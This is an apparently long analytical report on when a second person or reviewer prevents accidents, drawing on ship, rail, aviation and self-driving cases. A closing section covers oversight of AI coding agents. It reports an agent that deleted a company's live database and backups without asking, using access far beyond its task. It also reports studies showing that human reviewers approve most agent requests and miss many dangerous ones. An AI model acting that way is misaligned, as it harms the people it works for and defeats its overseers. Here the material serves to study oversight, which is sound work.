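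Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have done better than either the operator or a second employee, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident with the braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The manufacturer ran these simulations itself, but they include cases in which a shouted warning would probably not have prevented the collision. After the crash, Uber restored the second employee, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking on. These changes were sensible, but because Uber made them together, nobody could tell from its later record how much the second employee contributed.

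### Alone on the bridge

On March 10, 2025, the container ship *Solong* ran into the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker loaded with jet fuel and anchored off the Humber estuary in England. Mark Pernia, a sailor working at the *Solong*'s bow, died. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025) gives basic facts but not causes. The *Solong*'s captain was the lone watchkeeper, visibility in the area varied between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout. Rules require a dedicated lookout at night and in fog, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*, though the tanker's operator replied that watch requirements differ for ships at anchor.

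The captain's criminal trial produced a more detailed account. In February 2026 a jury convicted the captain, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Motin had testified that he saw the tanker but could not switch from autopilot to manual steering. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge, Baker (2026), rejected this and thought it more likely that Motin kept no proper lookout for about 45 minutes and noticed the tanker only around the moment of impact. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of that time, so if the judge is right, none of the three was keeping a proper lookout then.

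A dedicated lookout would probably have prevented the collision. The *Solong*'s radar picked up the tanker more than half an hour beforehand. A lookout relying only on eyesight would have had much less time. At 16 knots, the ship covered 2 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes and 0.25 in less than a minute. Baker was sure that Motin believed half a nautical mile was enough for an emergency stop, so in the worst visibility a lookout might have seen the tanker too late to avoid it. Even a late sighting could have saved Pernia's life, because the judge found that sounding the general alarm would "surely" have done so.

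Motin also routinely sailed with the bridge watch alarm off, but Baker called it "speculative" to suggest that the alarm would have prevented the accident. That caution makes sense, because the alarm sounds if nobody resets it within a set period of 3 to 12 minutes, and a captain who is awake but not looking out can keep resetting it.

The bridge alarm would probably have been more useful on the *NCL Salten*, a container ship that ran aground near Trondheim, Norway, on May 22, 2025, and stopped seven metres from a cabin. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the second officer admitted to falling asleep while alone on watch and was charged with negligent navigation. Inspectors found that the alarm had been off, according to *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (The Maritime Executive, 2025).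 Had it been on, the sleeping officer would not have reset it, so it would have grown louder and then called other officers. A lookout would probably also have woken the officer, or at least noticed when the ship failed to turn into the fjord. Under Norwegian regulations, two people should normally be on the bridge day and night, although the Norwegian Maritime Authority says an officer may be the sole lookout in daylight if a risk assessment supports it.

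### When the second person is somewhere else

Some ships have a second person on duty who is not on the bridge when needed. Three examples come from *Report on marine accident* (2017) by AIBN, Norway's accident investigator; *MV Kairit* (2025) by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit; and *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* (2026) in The Maritime Executive.

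| Ship | Who was on the bridge | Where the other person was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Godfjord*, a ferry, 2015 | The captain, who was looking at work orders and thought the autopilot was on | The lookout had not come up after departure | Ran aground |
| *Kairit*, a cargo ship, 2024 | The chief officer, who fell asleep | The chief officer had sent the seaman on a safety check | Nearly ran aground |
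| *Hafnia Nile*, a tanker, 2024 | A seaman | The officer of the watch was writing reports behind a curtain | Hit an anchored tanker; one death |

A rule requiring a larger crew would have solved the problem on these ships only if it also kept people at their posts. On the *Hafnia Nile*, the reports could have waited until the next day. The officer had also rested for only two of the previous 38.5 hours, and so might have performed badly even at the window. Another example is the *BBC Marmara*, which ran aground off Scotland in 2021. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) lists the removal of both the lookout and the watch alarm among the safety issues.

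Investigators do not always recommend a second person. In 2020 the skipper of a Norwegian fishing boat fell asleep while an automatic system steered it along a set route, and the boat hit a fish farm and later sank. NSIA's *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre* (2021) suggests steering by hand near port, which would have given the skipper something to do. Steering by hand costs much less than hiring another crew member, but a very tired skipper might still fall asleep.

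These cases fit a pattern that Britain's MAIB described in its 2004 *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study*, a review of 66 accidents and near-collisions involving merchant ships from 1994 to 2003. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and two thirds of the ships in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout. A third of all the night-time accidents involved a sole watchkeeper.

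The meaning of that last figure depends on how common lone watches were. Lone watches had twice the accident rate of other watches if officers stood watch alone for a fifth of all hours at night, but only half the rate if they did so for half of those hours. The study also found that on many of the ships only the master and the chief officer shared the watches, which left both tired.

MAIB therefore recommended that ships over 500 gross tonnes carry a master and at least two other watchkeeping officers. The additional officer would often be asleep while someone else was on watch, but would let the others sleep too. Investigators can easily overlook this benefit if they ask only who was missing from the bridge. The *Solong* appears to have met this standard, since it had both a chief officer and a second officer, but it still had no lookout. Fatigue still matters on smaller vessels. When the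 trawler *Crystal Stream* ran aground in Scotland in June 2025, the skipper was alone on watch and "highly likely fatigued", according to Baird Maritime's *MAIB*.

### Two jobs for one controller

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. One tower controller was handling both the helicopters and the aircraft taking off and landing, although the tower could assign these jobs to two people.

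A separate helicopter controller would have had fewer aircraft to watch and more time to tell the helicopter's crew exactly where the jet was. Either controller might also have warned both crews that they were about to collide. But the helicopter's crew had told the tower they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, so a second controller might also have trusted them to do so.

In its final findings, from January 2026, the NTSB treated the combined positions as one cause among several. It put more emphasis on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not acted on evidence of the danger, and had relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB also found that the workload of the combined positions reduced the tower team's awareness of the traffic, which contributed to the team giving the pilots inadequate information and issuing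 no safety alert.

That weighting seems right. On that route, a helicopter at the maximum permitted height could pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. Splitting the positions would have made a collision less likely, but the controllers would still have had to catch every mistake, whereas keeping helicopters off the route while aircraft are landing removes the hazard.

### Two people who failed together

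In October 2009, Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew more than 100 miles past its destination, Minneapolis, after losing contact with controllers for over an hour. Both pilots were awake, but the NTSB found that they had their laptops open, had become absorbed in a conversation about the airline's new scheduling system, and had stopped monitoring the radio and the flight's progress. They realised their mistake when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land.

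The second pilot contributed to the problem here because the first officer was explaining the system to the captain. A lone pilot would have had no one to discuss it with, though boredom might have led to another distraction. The flight attendant helped by having a different job and a different source of information, the arrival time.

On January 25, 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air Airbus A320 fell asleep on a flight from Kendari to Jakarta, Indonesia. The captain had asked to rest, leaving the co-pilot in charge. The co-pilot, who had one-month-old twins at home and had slept badly, also fell asleep. Controllers could not reach the aircraft. About 28 minutes after the co-pilot's last radio message, the captain woke and found that the aircraft was off course. It landed safely with 153 passengers on board.

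This resembles eMCO, except that nobody had planned for it. It supports the concern from the European experiments that the pilot on duty may be a greater risk than the one asleep. Indonesia's investigators recommended procedures for regular cockpit checks. A check every 15 minutes would have fallen at least once within those 28 minutes. The flight doesn't show how often this happens, and an eMCO aircraft would probably have an alarm to wake the pilots. But on this flight the second pilot was already asleep, so he provided no protection until he happened to wake.

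A crew can also notice a problem without solving it. In July 2024 the cargo ship *Yangze 7* ran into a towboat, the *Miss Peggy*, in the Houston Ship Channel, killing one of the towboat's crew. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* describes four people on the ship's bridge and another on the bow. The pilot, a local specialist who guides ships through the channel, was on a personal phone call. The officer of the watch told investigators about becoming increasingly worried that the pilot would give a wrong order during the call, but the call went on. The rest of the crew were watching an oncoming gas carrier. The person on the bow reported the towboat only when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead.

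The investigators blamed poor lookout by the teams on both vessels, made worse by the pilot's phone call. Another person would probably not have solved the problem, since there were already five on the *Yangze 7*. The US Navy collisions of 2017 also involved ships with several people on the bridge. The *Yangze 7* lacked someone assigned to watch the water ahead and an officer willing and able to make the pilot end the call.

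### The two-person cockpit rule

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would take the place of a pilot who left.

The flight attendant could have opened the door to let the captain back in, and might have deterred the co-pilot from trying to crash the aircraft. But a determined pilot could have overpowered the attendant or crashed before anyone could intervene, especially close to the ground. The French investigators' final recommendations focused on pilots' mental health, when doctors should report a dangerous illness, and support for pilots who fear losing their licence.

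The rule also created risks. Swapping a pilot for a flight attendant can keep the cockpit door open for longer, at a moment a hijacker on board could predict. It also takes the attendant away from the cabin and gives more people access to the controls. In 2016 EASA let airlines assess the risks and decide whether to keep the rule, and the main German airlines, including Lufthansa and Germanwings, dropped it in 2017.

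Even a tiny risk from each exchange can matter because there are so many exchanges. Suppose that pilots leave the cockpit 10 million times a year and that the rule prevents one deliberate crash every ten years. The rule would then prevent one crash per 100 million exchanges. If the exchanges themselves caused a crash once in 100 million times, the rule would cause as many crashes as it prevented. These numbers are illustrative. No one could measure a risk that small, so regulators had to rely on judgement both when they introduced the rule and when they relaxed it.

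Relaxing the rule does not weaken the case for a second pilot, because a flight attendant who visits for a few minutes usually cannot fly the aircraft or recognise a wrong setting. But the episode shows why a regulator should ask what a second person will do before requiring one, even after a terrible accident.

### Why accident reports mislead in both directions

Investigators never see most of the accidents that a second person prevents. Suppose 1,000 lone operators and 1,000 pairs each make one mistake that will cause an accident unless a colleague catches it, and colleagues catch 80% of these mistakes. Investigators will write 1,000 reports about lone operators and 200 about pairs. The second person failed in all 200, so someone who reads only those reports might conclude that second people are useless. Someone who reads only the other 1,000 might conclude that a colleague would have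 prevented all of those accidents, when 200 would have happened anyway.

Removing a person can also prevent accidents, but investigation reports don't record this because nobody investigates a safe journey. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says some railways argue that lone operators pay more attention because they have nobody to rely on and fewer conversations to distract them. If that is true, some trains have arrived safely because there was no conductor on board.

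Investigators know in hindsight which warning mattered, so they can easily imagine a second person noticing it. At Lac-Mégantic, the Canadian investigators were right not to assume that a conductor would have worried about the smoke, since a real one might have been as tired as the engineer and keen to get to the hotel.

One remedy is to start from how often real colleagues intervene, which experiments such as the 1971 one on incapacitated captains can measure. Investigators could also collect more reports of close calls, including those where a second person caught or caused the mistake. Northwest 188 is useful partly because investigators examined it even though it ended safely, which left a public record that a flight attendant's question got two pilots to look up from their laptops.

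## Surveys and measurements of fatigue and workload

Most shifts worked by tired crews end without an accident, so investigators seldom study them. Researchers can study them by asking crews how they feel or by measuring their sleep and alertness. In smaller crews, they look for both too much work and too little. Fewer people have to do the same work in the same time when something goes wrong, and the person on duty may otherwise spend hours with little to do and nobody to talk to.

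Both problems can affect the same person within about an hour. In the interrupted flights of the European A320 experiment, three captains flew alone for just over an hour before the engine fire. The table gives their average ratings from *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025).

| Captains' own rating | Start of flying alone | After an hour alone | After the fire |
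|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | 3.7 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

A workload of 4 means that less important tasks are suffering and the pilot could not work at this level for very long. The captains felt much more alert after the fire, but people can feel alert without thinking clearly. The captains were also short of sleep.

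### The US Navy's smaller crews

From 2003 to 2012 the US Navy cut the crews of its ships under an initiative called "optimal manning", expecting new equipment and more efficient working to save labour. According to *Navy Force Structure* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, personnel costs fell for most types of ship, but higher maintenance costs offset the savings. Maintenance backlogs grew during the initiative and kept growing for most types of ship afterwards, even though the Navy had partly restored the crews.

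The remaining sailors worked longer hours. GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) cites a Navy study in which sailors worked up to 20 hours a week more than they were supposed to, not counting training and some other duties. The Navy also left out work in port when it calculated crew sizes, although ships still need repairs there while sailors take leave and catch up on training.

GAO reported that maintenance overran on 107 of 169 surface ships from 2011 to 2016, and that the Navy lost 6,603 days of operations as a result. Smaller crews can't account for all of these delays, because the Navy's shipyards also had problems.

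In June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. Two months later the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still going without adequate rest* (2021) reports that fatigue was a factor in both collisions. A month before the first collision, GAO had warned that smaller crews might be overburdened and working long hours.

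Both ships had several people on the bridge, but the crews lacked rest and particular skills. Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021) reports that the *Fitzgerald* had gone without quartermasters, who specialise in navigation, for some time. The *McCain* had borrowed sailors from other ships to steer it, and they had no training on its control system. While moving controls from one console to another just before the collision, the crew wrongly believed that they had lost steering. The control system was supposed to save labour, but it introduced a new way to make a mistake, and the crew did not know the system well enough to recover.

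After the collisions, the Navy told commanders to give sailors at least seven hours' sleep and limit shifts to eight hours and workdays to 12. But Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue* (2021) reports that only 40% of surface ships had adopted the sleep minimum when GAO surveyed officers. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) uses the same survey, of a representative sample of officers in 2020, to estimate that 14% had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment and 67% had slept five hours or less.

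The average shortfall from ships' required crew size also rose, from 8% in October 2016, before the collisions, to 15% in September 2020. The Navy's internal reports understated this because they compared crews with the number of funded positions rather than the number required according to its own workload studies. If a ship has 85% of the people it needs and the work stays the same, each person has to do about 18% more, which is another 12 hours for someone who would otherwise work 70 hours a week.

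The Navy partly reversed the cuts. It said in 2023 that ships had on average 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017, according to Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023). The shortfall could still have grown if the Navy's estimate of how many sailors it needed rose faster than crew sizes.

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reports that sailors in the Navy's own survey still averaged only 5.25 hours of sleep a day, with 6.26 hours available for it. The Navy's standard is at least 7.5 hours available. Adding sailors would spread the work and could help close that gap of about an hour and a quarter, but it would do less about the further hour when sailors had time to sleep but were awake. Sailors named workload as the main cause of poor sleep and uncomfortable mattresses as the second.

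These figures come from sailors' own reports, and only 43% completed the voluntary survey in 2022. Tired sailors might have been more eager to complain or too busy to reply. By 2023, the Navy had also tested sleep-tracking rings and watches on 11 ships, and these too recorded less sleep than is healthy. The survey result is therefore unlikely to be mainly exaggeration, though the 11 ships may not represent the fleet.

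In late 2023 the Navy still lacked nearly 14,000 of the enlisted sailors it needed to crew its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines, according to Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea*. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's manning shortage is hurting underway maintenance* reports that the backlog of repairs serious enough to limit a ship's missions rose from about 8,500 jobs to about 9,000 that year. Official crew numbers can overstate the help available, since some sailors assigned to a ship may not be available for duty. GAO recommended that the Navy compare the number of sailors assigned with the number available for duty, and by June 2025 the Navy had taken some action.

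GAO's latest follow-up, with entries up to January 2026, still lists four of its eight 2021 recommendations as open. The Navy has put one office in charge of fatigue and expects to have a plan by September 2027 for funding and carrying out a fatigue-management system. It expects to finish developing new mattresses by September 2028.

The Navy's record is good evidence that cutting a crew before reducing its workload can leave people exhausted and move costs from wages to repairs. It can't show how much of the fatigue came from the cuts, because the Navy changed other things too. For example, the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had spent 326 days at sea by May 2026, according to Military Times' *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* (2026). Comparing ships with similar deployments but different crew shortfalls would help separate the effect of the cuts. *These Navy ships have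 the most sailor burnout, study finds* (Seck, 2026) reports that exhaustion and stress were common across the Navy but worse on some ships.

### Two watches or three

Merchant ships allow a more direct comparison, because officers do the same job on different schedules. When two officers share the watch, each usually works six hours on and six off, for a total of 12 hours a day, while three officers usually each work four hours on and eight off, for a total of eight.

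International rules barely allow the two-watch system. One common version of the rules requires at least 77 hours of rest a week, which leaves 91 for work. Standing watch takes 84 of those, so an officer has one hour a day for paperwork, drills, inspections and getting the ship in and out of port. A ship that calls at several ports a week can easily need more than that.

Härmä and colleagues (2008) surveyed 185 Finnish bridge officers recruited through a professional association. Officers on a two-watch schedule reported shorter sleep than those on a three-watch schedule, and were more likely to report often nodding off on duty (7.3% compared with 1.5%). The two groups worked on different ships, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference.

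The EU-funded HORIZON project, which reported in 2012, avoided this problem by putting 90 officers through week-long simulated voyages. It recorded brain activity as well as the officers' own ratings. Officers on the two-watch system slept less and were sleepier. But under either system, at least four in ten of those who stood watch just after midnight fell asleep at least briefly during the week. A third officer therefore helps, but someone still has to work at the hour when people are sleepiest, which is a reason to have a lookout as well.

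Official records of rest are a poor guide to fatigue and workload. The World Maritime University's *A Culture of Adjustment* (2020) describes seafarers routinely altering their records to make them comply with the rules, and names crews too small for the work as an underlying cause. The university later surveyed more than 9,000 seafarers. About 64% admitted adjusting their records, and the average working week was about 75 hours. The ITF Seafarers' Trust, a charity with close ties to the International Transport Workers' Federation, funded both studies. Overworked seafarers may have been more likely to answer the survey. But people seldom confess to falsifying records they have kept honestly, so the practice is common even if 64% is too high.

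A shipping company could reduce a ship's crew by one officer, have the others work longer, and still show an inspector complete, compliant work-hour records. The inspector would learn more by comparing those records with port calls, engine logs and email timestamps.

### Train drivers who watch instead of drive

Railways classify automation from GoA0, where a driver runs the train by sight, to GoA4, where it runs with no staff on board. At GoA2 the train accelerates and brakes by itself, while the driver operates the doors, watches for trouble and takes over if necessary. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which GoA2 involved less work but more fatigue than GoA3, where nobody has to drive from the cab. If that is right, partial automation can make a job both easier and more tiring, and a railway that measured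 only workload would miss the fatigue.

Their own study, which the German research ministry funded, tested which sensors can detect a tired driver. Fourteen professional drivers used a simulator, and six others drove a real train on a closed line in Saxony. Each drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a memory task, then drove for another 15 minutes. The memory task was to listen to a series of numbers and type the current one or one heard up to three steps earlier. The drivers wore electrodes on the scalp, eye-tracking glasses, a chest strap for heartbeat, a breathing belt and a skin sensor. They also sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange target beside the track.

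| Measure | Simulator, first drive to second | Real train, first drive to second | Change expected from fatigue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness (1 to 9) | 3.2 to 5.5 (14 drivers) | 2.2 to 3.3 (6 drivers) | Yes |
| Variation between heartbeats | Rose (10) | Rose (5) | Yes |
| Breathing rate | Fell (10) | Fell (6) | Yes |
| Brain activity | Steady or fell (14) | Mixed (6) | No |
| Skin responses | 40.6 to 41.4 (10) | 46.2 to 58.6 (5) | No |
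| Blink duration | No change (9) | No change (3) | No |
| Time to react to a target | 4.5 to 3.7 seconds (13) | 11.7 to 3.5 seconds (3) | No |

None of the changes was statistically significant. For the real train, this is very weak evidence that nothing changed, because the sample was too small for any result to be significant. Even if the heart measure had no tendency to change, it would move in the same direction in all five drivers one time in 16 by chance, and researchers normally require a probability below one in 20. With six drivers the probability is one in 32, which is still too high for a study that tests several measures at once.

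Bosch and colleagues recommend heart and breathing sensors as the most promising because both sets of readings changed as expected in both settings. This is a reasonable guide to what to test next, but the study had no group that rested for an hour between drives, so the changes might only reflect people relaxing as they got used to the experiment. The memory task also tires people by making them concentrate, whereas a GoA2 driver gets tired from having too little to do. The drivers on the real train controlled the speed themselves, so the study did not measure the effect of automation on fatigue.

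The drivers felt sleepier while reacting faster, probably because of practice. A railway therefore can't rely on simple responses to find out whether a driver is alert. Drivers can learn to work a vigilance pedal or button almost automatically. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) notes that in the 2003 Waterfall accident in Australia, a pedal of this kind stayed down although the driver was incapacitated. A conductor who talks to the driver might notice more, but this study didn't test that.

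### What airline pilots report

Roelen and colleagues also surveyed European pilots for the eMCO project, with EU funding. They distributed the questionnaire through airlines and pilots' unions in late 2023, and Franklin posted an invitation to pilots on EASA's website. They received 6,645 complete responses and analysed 6,300. Another 4,646 people started the survey but did not finish it.

Of the 4,161 pilots who described a specific type of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% mentioned stomach illness. Over their careers, pilots had asked a colleague about fitness to fly an average of 43 times because of fatigue and nine times for medical reasons. Most had also felt groggy after waking during a flight.

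The survey is better for ranking problems than for measuring how often they occur. On average, pilots reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague once every 10,000 flying hours, about 220 times the rate in the American study of medical incapacitation cited earlier. Some pilots probably counted colleagues who had fallen asleep. A few very high answers also raised the averages, and some pilots gave 999 as the number of times they had questioned a colleague's fitness. Pilots who had seen an incapacitation, or who opposed smaller crews, may have been more likely to respond.

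The survey shows that having two pilots has not solved the problem of fatigue, and many respondents blamed their rosters. It does not show that flying alone is more tiring, because these pilots were describing today's crews. Supporters of eMCO could fairly argue that a planned sleep is better than two tired pilots trying to stay awake. Opponents could reply that a tired pilot is safer with a colleague who notices. Neither side has the measurements to settle this. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 journal articles and ten other reports, and found none that adequately measured the effect of being alone in the cockpit for a long time.

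The project also consulted regulators, organisations representing pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers, and manufacturers including Airbus, Embraer and Dassault. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, describes three workshops, the last of which attracted fewer participants than planned. Because the subject was sensitive, EASA asked the project to stop promoting its website, and the researchers stayed away from public conferences. The workshops helped the researchers find objections and practical problems but did not measure fatigue.

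### Safety drivers and remote supervisors

There is much less research on the safety drivers who sit in self-driving test cars. Chu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them about coping with imperfect software and the risks of the job, but did not measure their fatigue. Most of the relevant measurements come from ordinary drivers using automation.

Automation reduces how hard drivers feel they are working. De Winter and colleagues (2014) combined earlier studies and found an average workload of about 44 out of 100 for manual driving, 39 with cruise control that keeps a safe distance, and 23 when the car also steered. In highly automated cars, drivers completed about two and a half times as many tasks on a screen as when driving manually, so they did not necessarily use their spare capacity to watch the road. They noticed more of their surroundings than manual drivers did if they had a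 reason to look, but less if they were doing something else.

Less work does not always make people drowsy. Lohani and colleagues (2021) had 71 people drive four partly automated cars on American motorways. The drivers' heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, and reaction times were about the same with the automation on or off. This is strong evidence against an immediate loss of alertness, but the drivers were new to the technology. A safety driver who has watched the same car drive well for six months may behave differently, as the operator in Tempe did.

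The closest evidence on remote supervisors comes from drones. Cummings and colleagues (2013) had volunteers supervise several simulated drones for four hours, with something to do only every 10 to 30 minutes. The volunteers were distracted almost half the time. But four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, and the second-best did well by checking back regularly. So a supervisor may not need to watch constantly if problems develop slowly, and regular checks would suit a ship in the open ocean much better than a truck on a motorway.

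Real drone crews have also complained of too much work. In US Air Force surveys, they named long hours, shift work and too few staff among their main sources of stress. Assigning more vehicles to each member of a company's remote staff might well keep them more alert on a quiet night, but it would leave them with less spare capacity when many vehicles needed help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Giving staff other work that they can drop immediately, such as reviewing recordings of earlier trips, would relieve boredom without using up that capacity.

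## Human and machine review of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software or machinery, often in many steps, to finish a task. A developer supervising a coding agent has much the same problem as a remote supervisor on a quiet night, because both must notice the rare harmful action when nearly everything that happens is harmless. There is more data on coding agents than on most other kinds because the software can record every request for permission and every answer.

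Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a fault in how its website displays old orders. The agent can edit the shop's code, run commands and connect to the live orders database. It decides that the orders table has the wrong structure and prepares a command to delete the table and build a new one.

### Where review can happen

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, sometimes watched it, and reviewed the result. Many agents also have an approval step, where they must wait for permission before acting. The table applies these checks to the shop.

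| Check | What the developer does | Would it save the orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Gives the agent a password that can read the database but not delete from it | Yes, even if nobody is paying attention |
| Joint planning | Reads and corrects the agent's proposed steps | Only if the plan mentions the deletion |
| Approval step | Allows or refuses each command | Only if the developer reads the command and understands it |
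| Live monitoring | Watches the agent and can interrupt it | Rarely, because a deletion can take seconds |
| Review of the finished work | Reads the new code and runs tests | No, although it may reveal the loss |

The developers rarely monitored agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers split work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Those who noticed an agent going wrong sometimes found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

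The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and how thoroughly they did it depended on the project. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems relied on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. To save time, some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. Neither shortcut would protect the shop, whose new orders table could pass every test while containing no orders.

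### How closely people read requests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most data on approvals. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

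People ask for fewer approvals as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts it.)

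Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is probably part of the explanation, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away briefly could miss a whole turn.

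The same research examined almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records.

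Wu, Wermke and colleagues independently surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer at the shop could therefore check every line of the new code and still approve the deletion without reading it.

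Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types.

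The survey was not representative. The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the responses, mostly because people had finished too fast, and the rest are developers' own accounts of what they do. Some of the actions developers approved without reading may also have been harmless. More encouragingly, developers who inspected a marked-up list of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live databases without checking them. These developers may simply be more careful, but a clear display of the pending changes could also make a request easier to judge.

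Anthropic hired a research company to test whether people miss dangerous permission requests. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

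The testers had less reason to be careful than the shop's developer because they were not working on their own projects and had no customers to lose. People who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who finished sooner. But a developer who was three times as careful would still have missed more than half of the dangerous commands.

### When an agent did damage

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, the agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor and reportedly used Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on the company's staging system, a copy used for testing. It deleted the data using an access token that gave it far more access than the task required.

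A press account, AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), adds that the agent had run into a credentials problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume without asking anyone. The deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. The press account gives the date as Friday, April 25, but the database's summary gives April 24, which was the Friday that week.

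The data loss and recovery are better established than the agent's reasons. PocketOS's founder reported both publicly, and the cloud company Railway restored the data and wrote about the incident, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

An approval step would have helped PocketOS only if the reviewer had realised that the volume held live data. A token that worked only on the test system would have prevented the deletion without relying on anyone's attention. Railway responded by extending its policy of delaying deletions, which is also more robust than adding an approver. The delay gives customers time to notice and reverse a mistake, much as a holding tank does for operators of a process plant.

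Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with the help of AI. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer's action rather than faulty AI-written code.

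The company and the press also disagree about how far Amazon restored human sign-off. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a senior vice president planned to require junior and mid-level staff to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* describes this as a rule already in force for all such changes. But Amazon denies that every AI-assisted change needs senior approval, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon probably tightened its reviews, but it is unclear which changes now need a second person's approval.

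Requiring sign-off on every change could also fail because reviewers don't have enough time. If eight junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day and each review takes 20 minutes, one senior engineer would need more than 13 hours a day to review them all. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. A rule that covered only changes to payments and live data would leave more time for each review.

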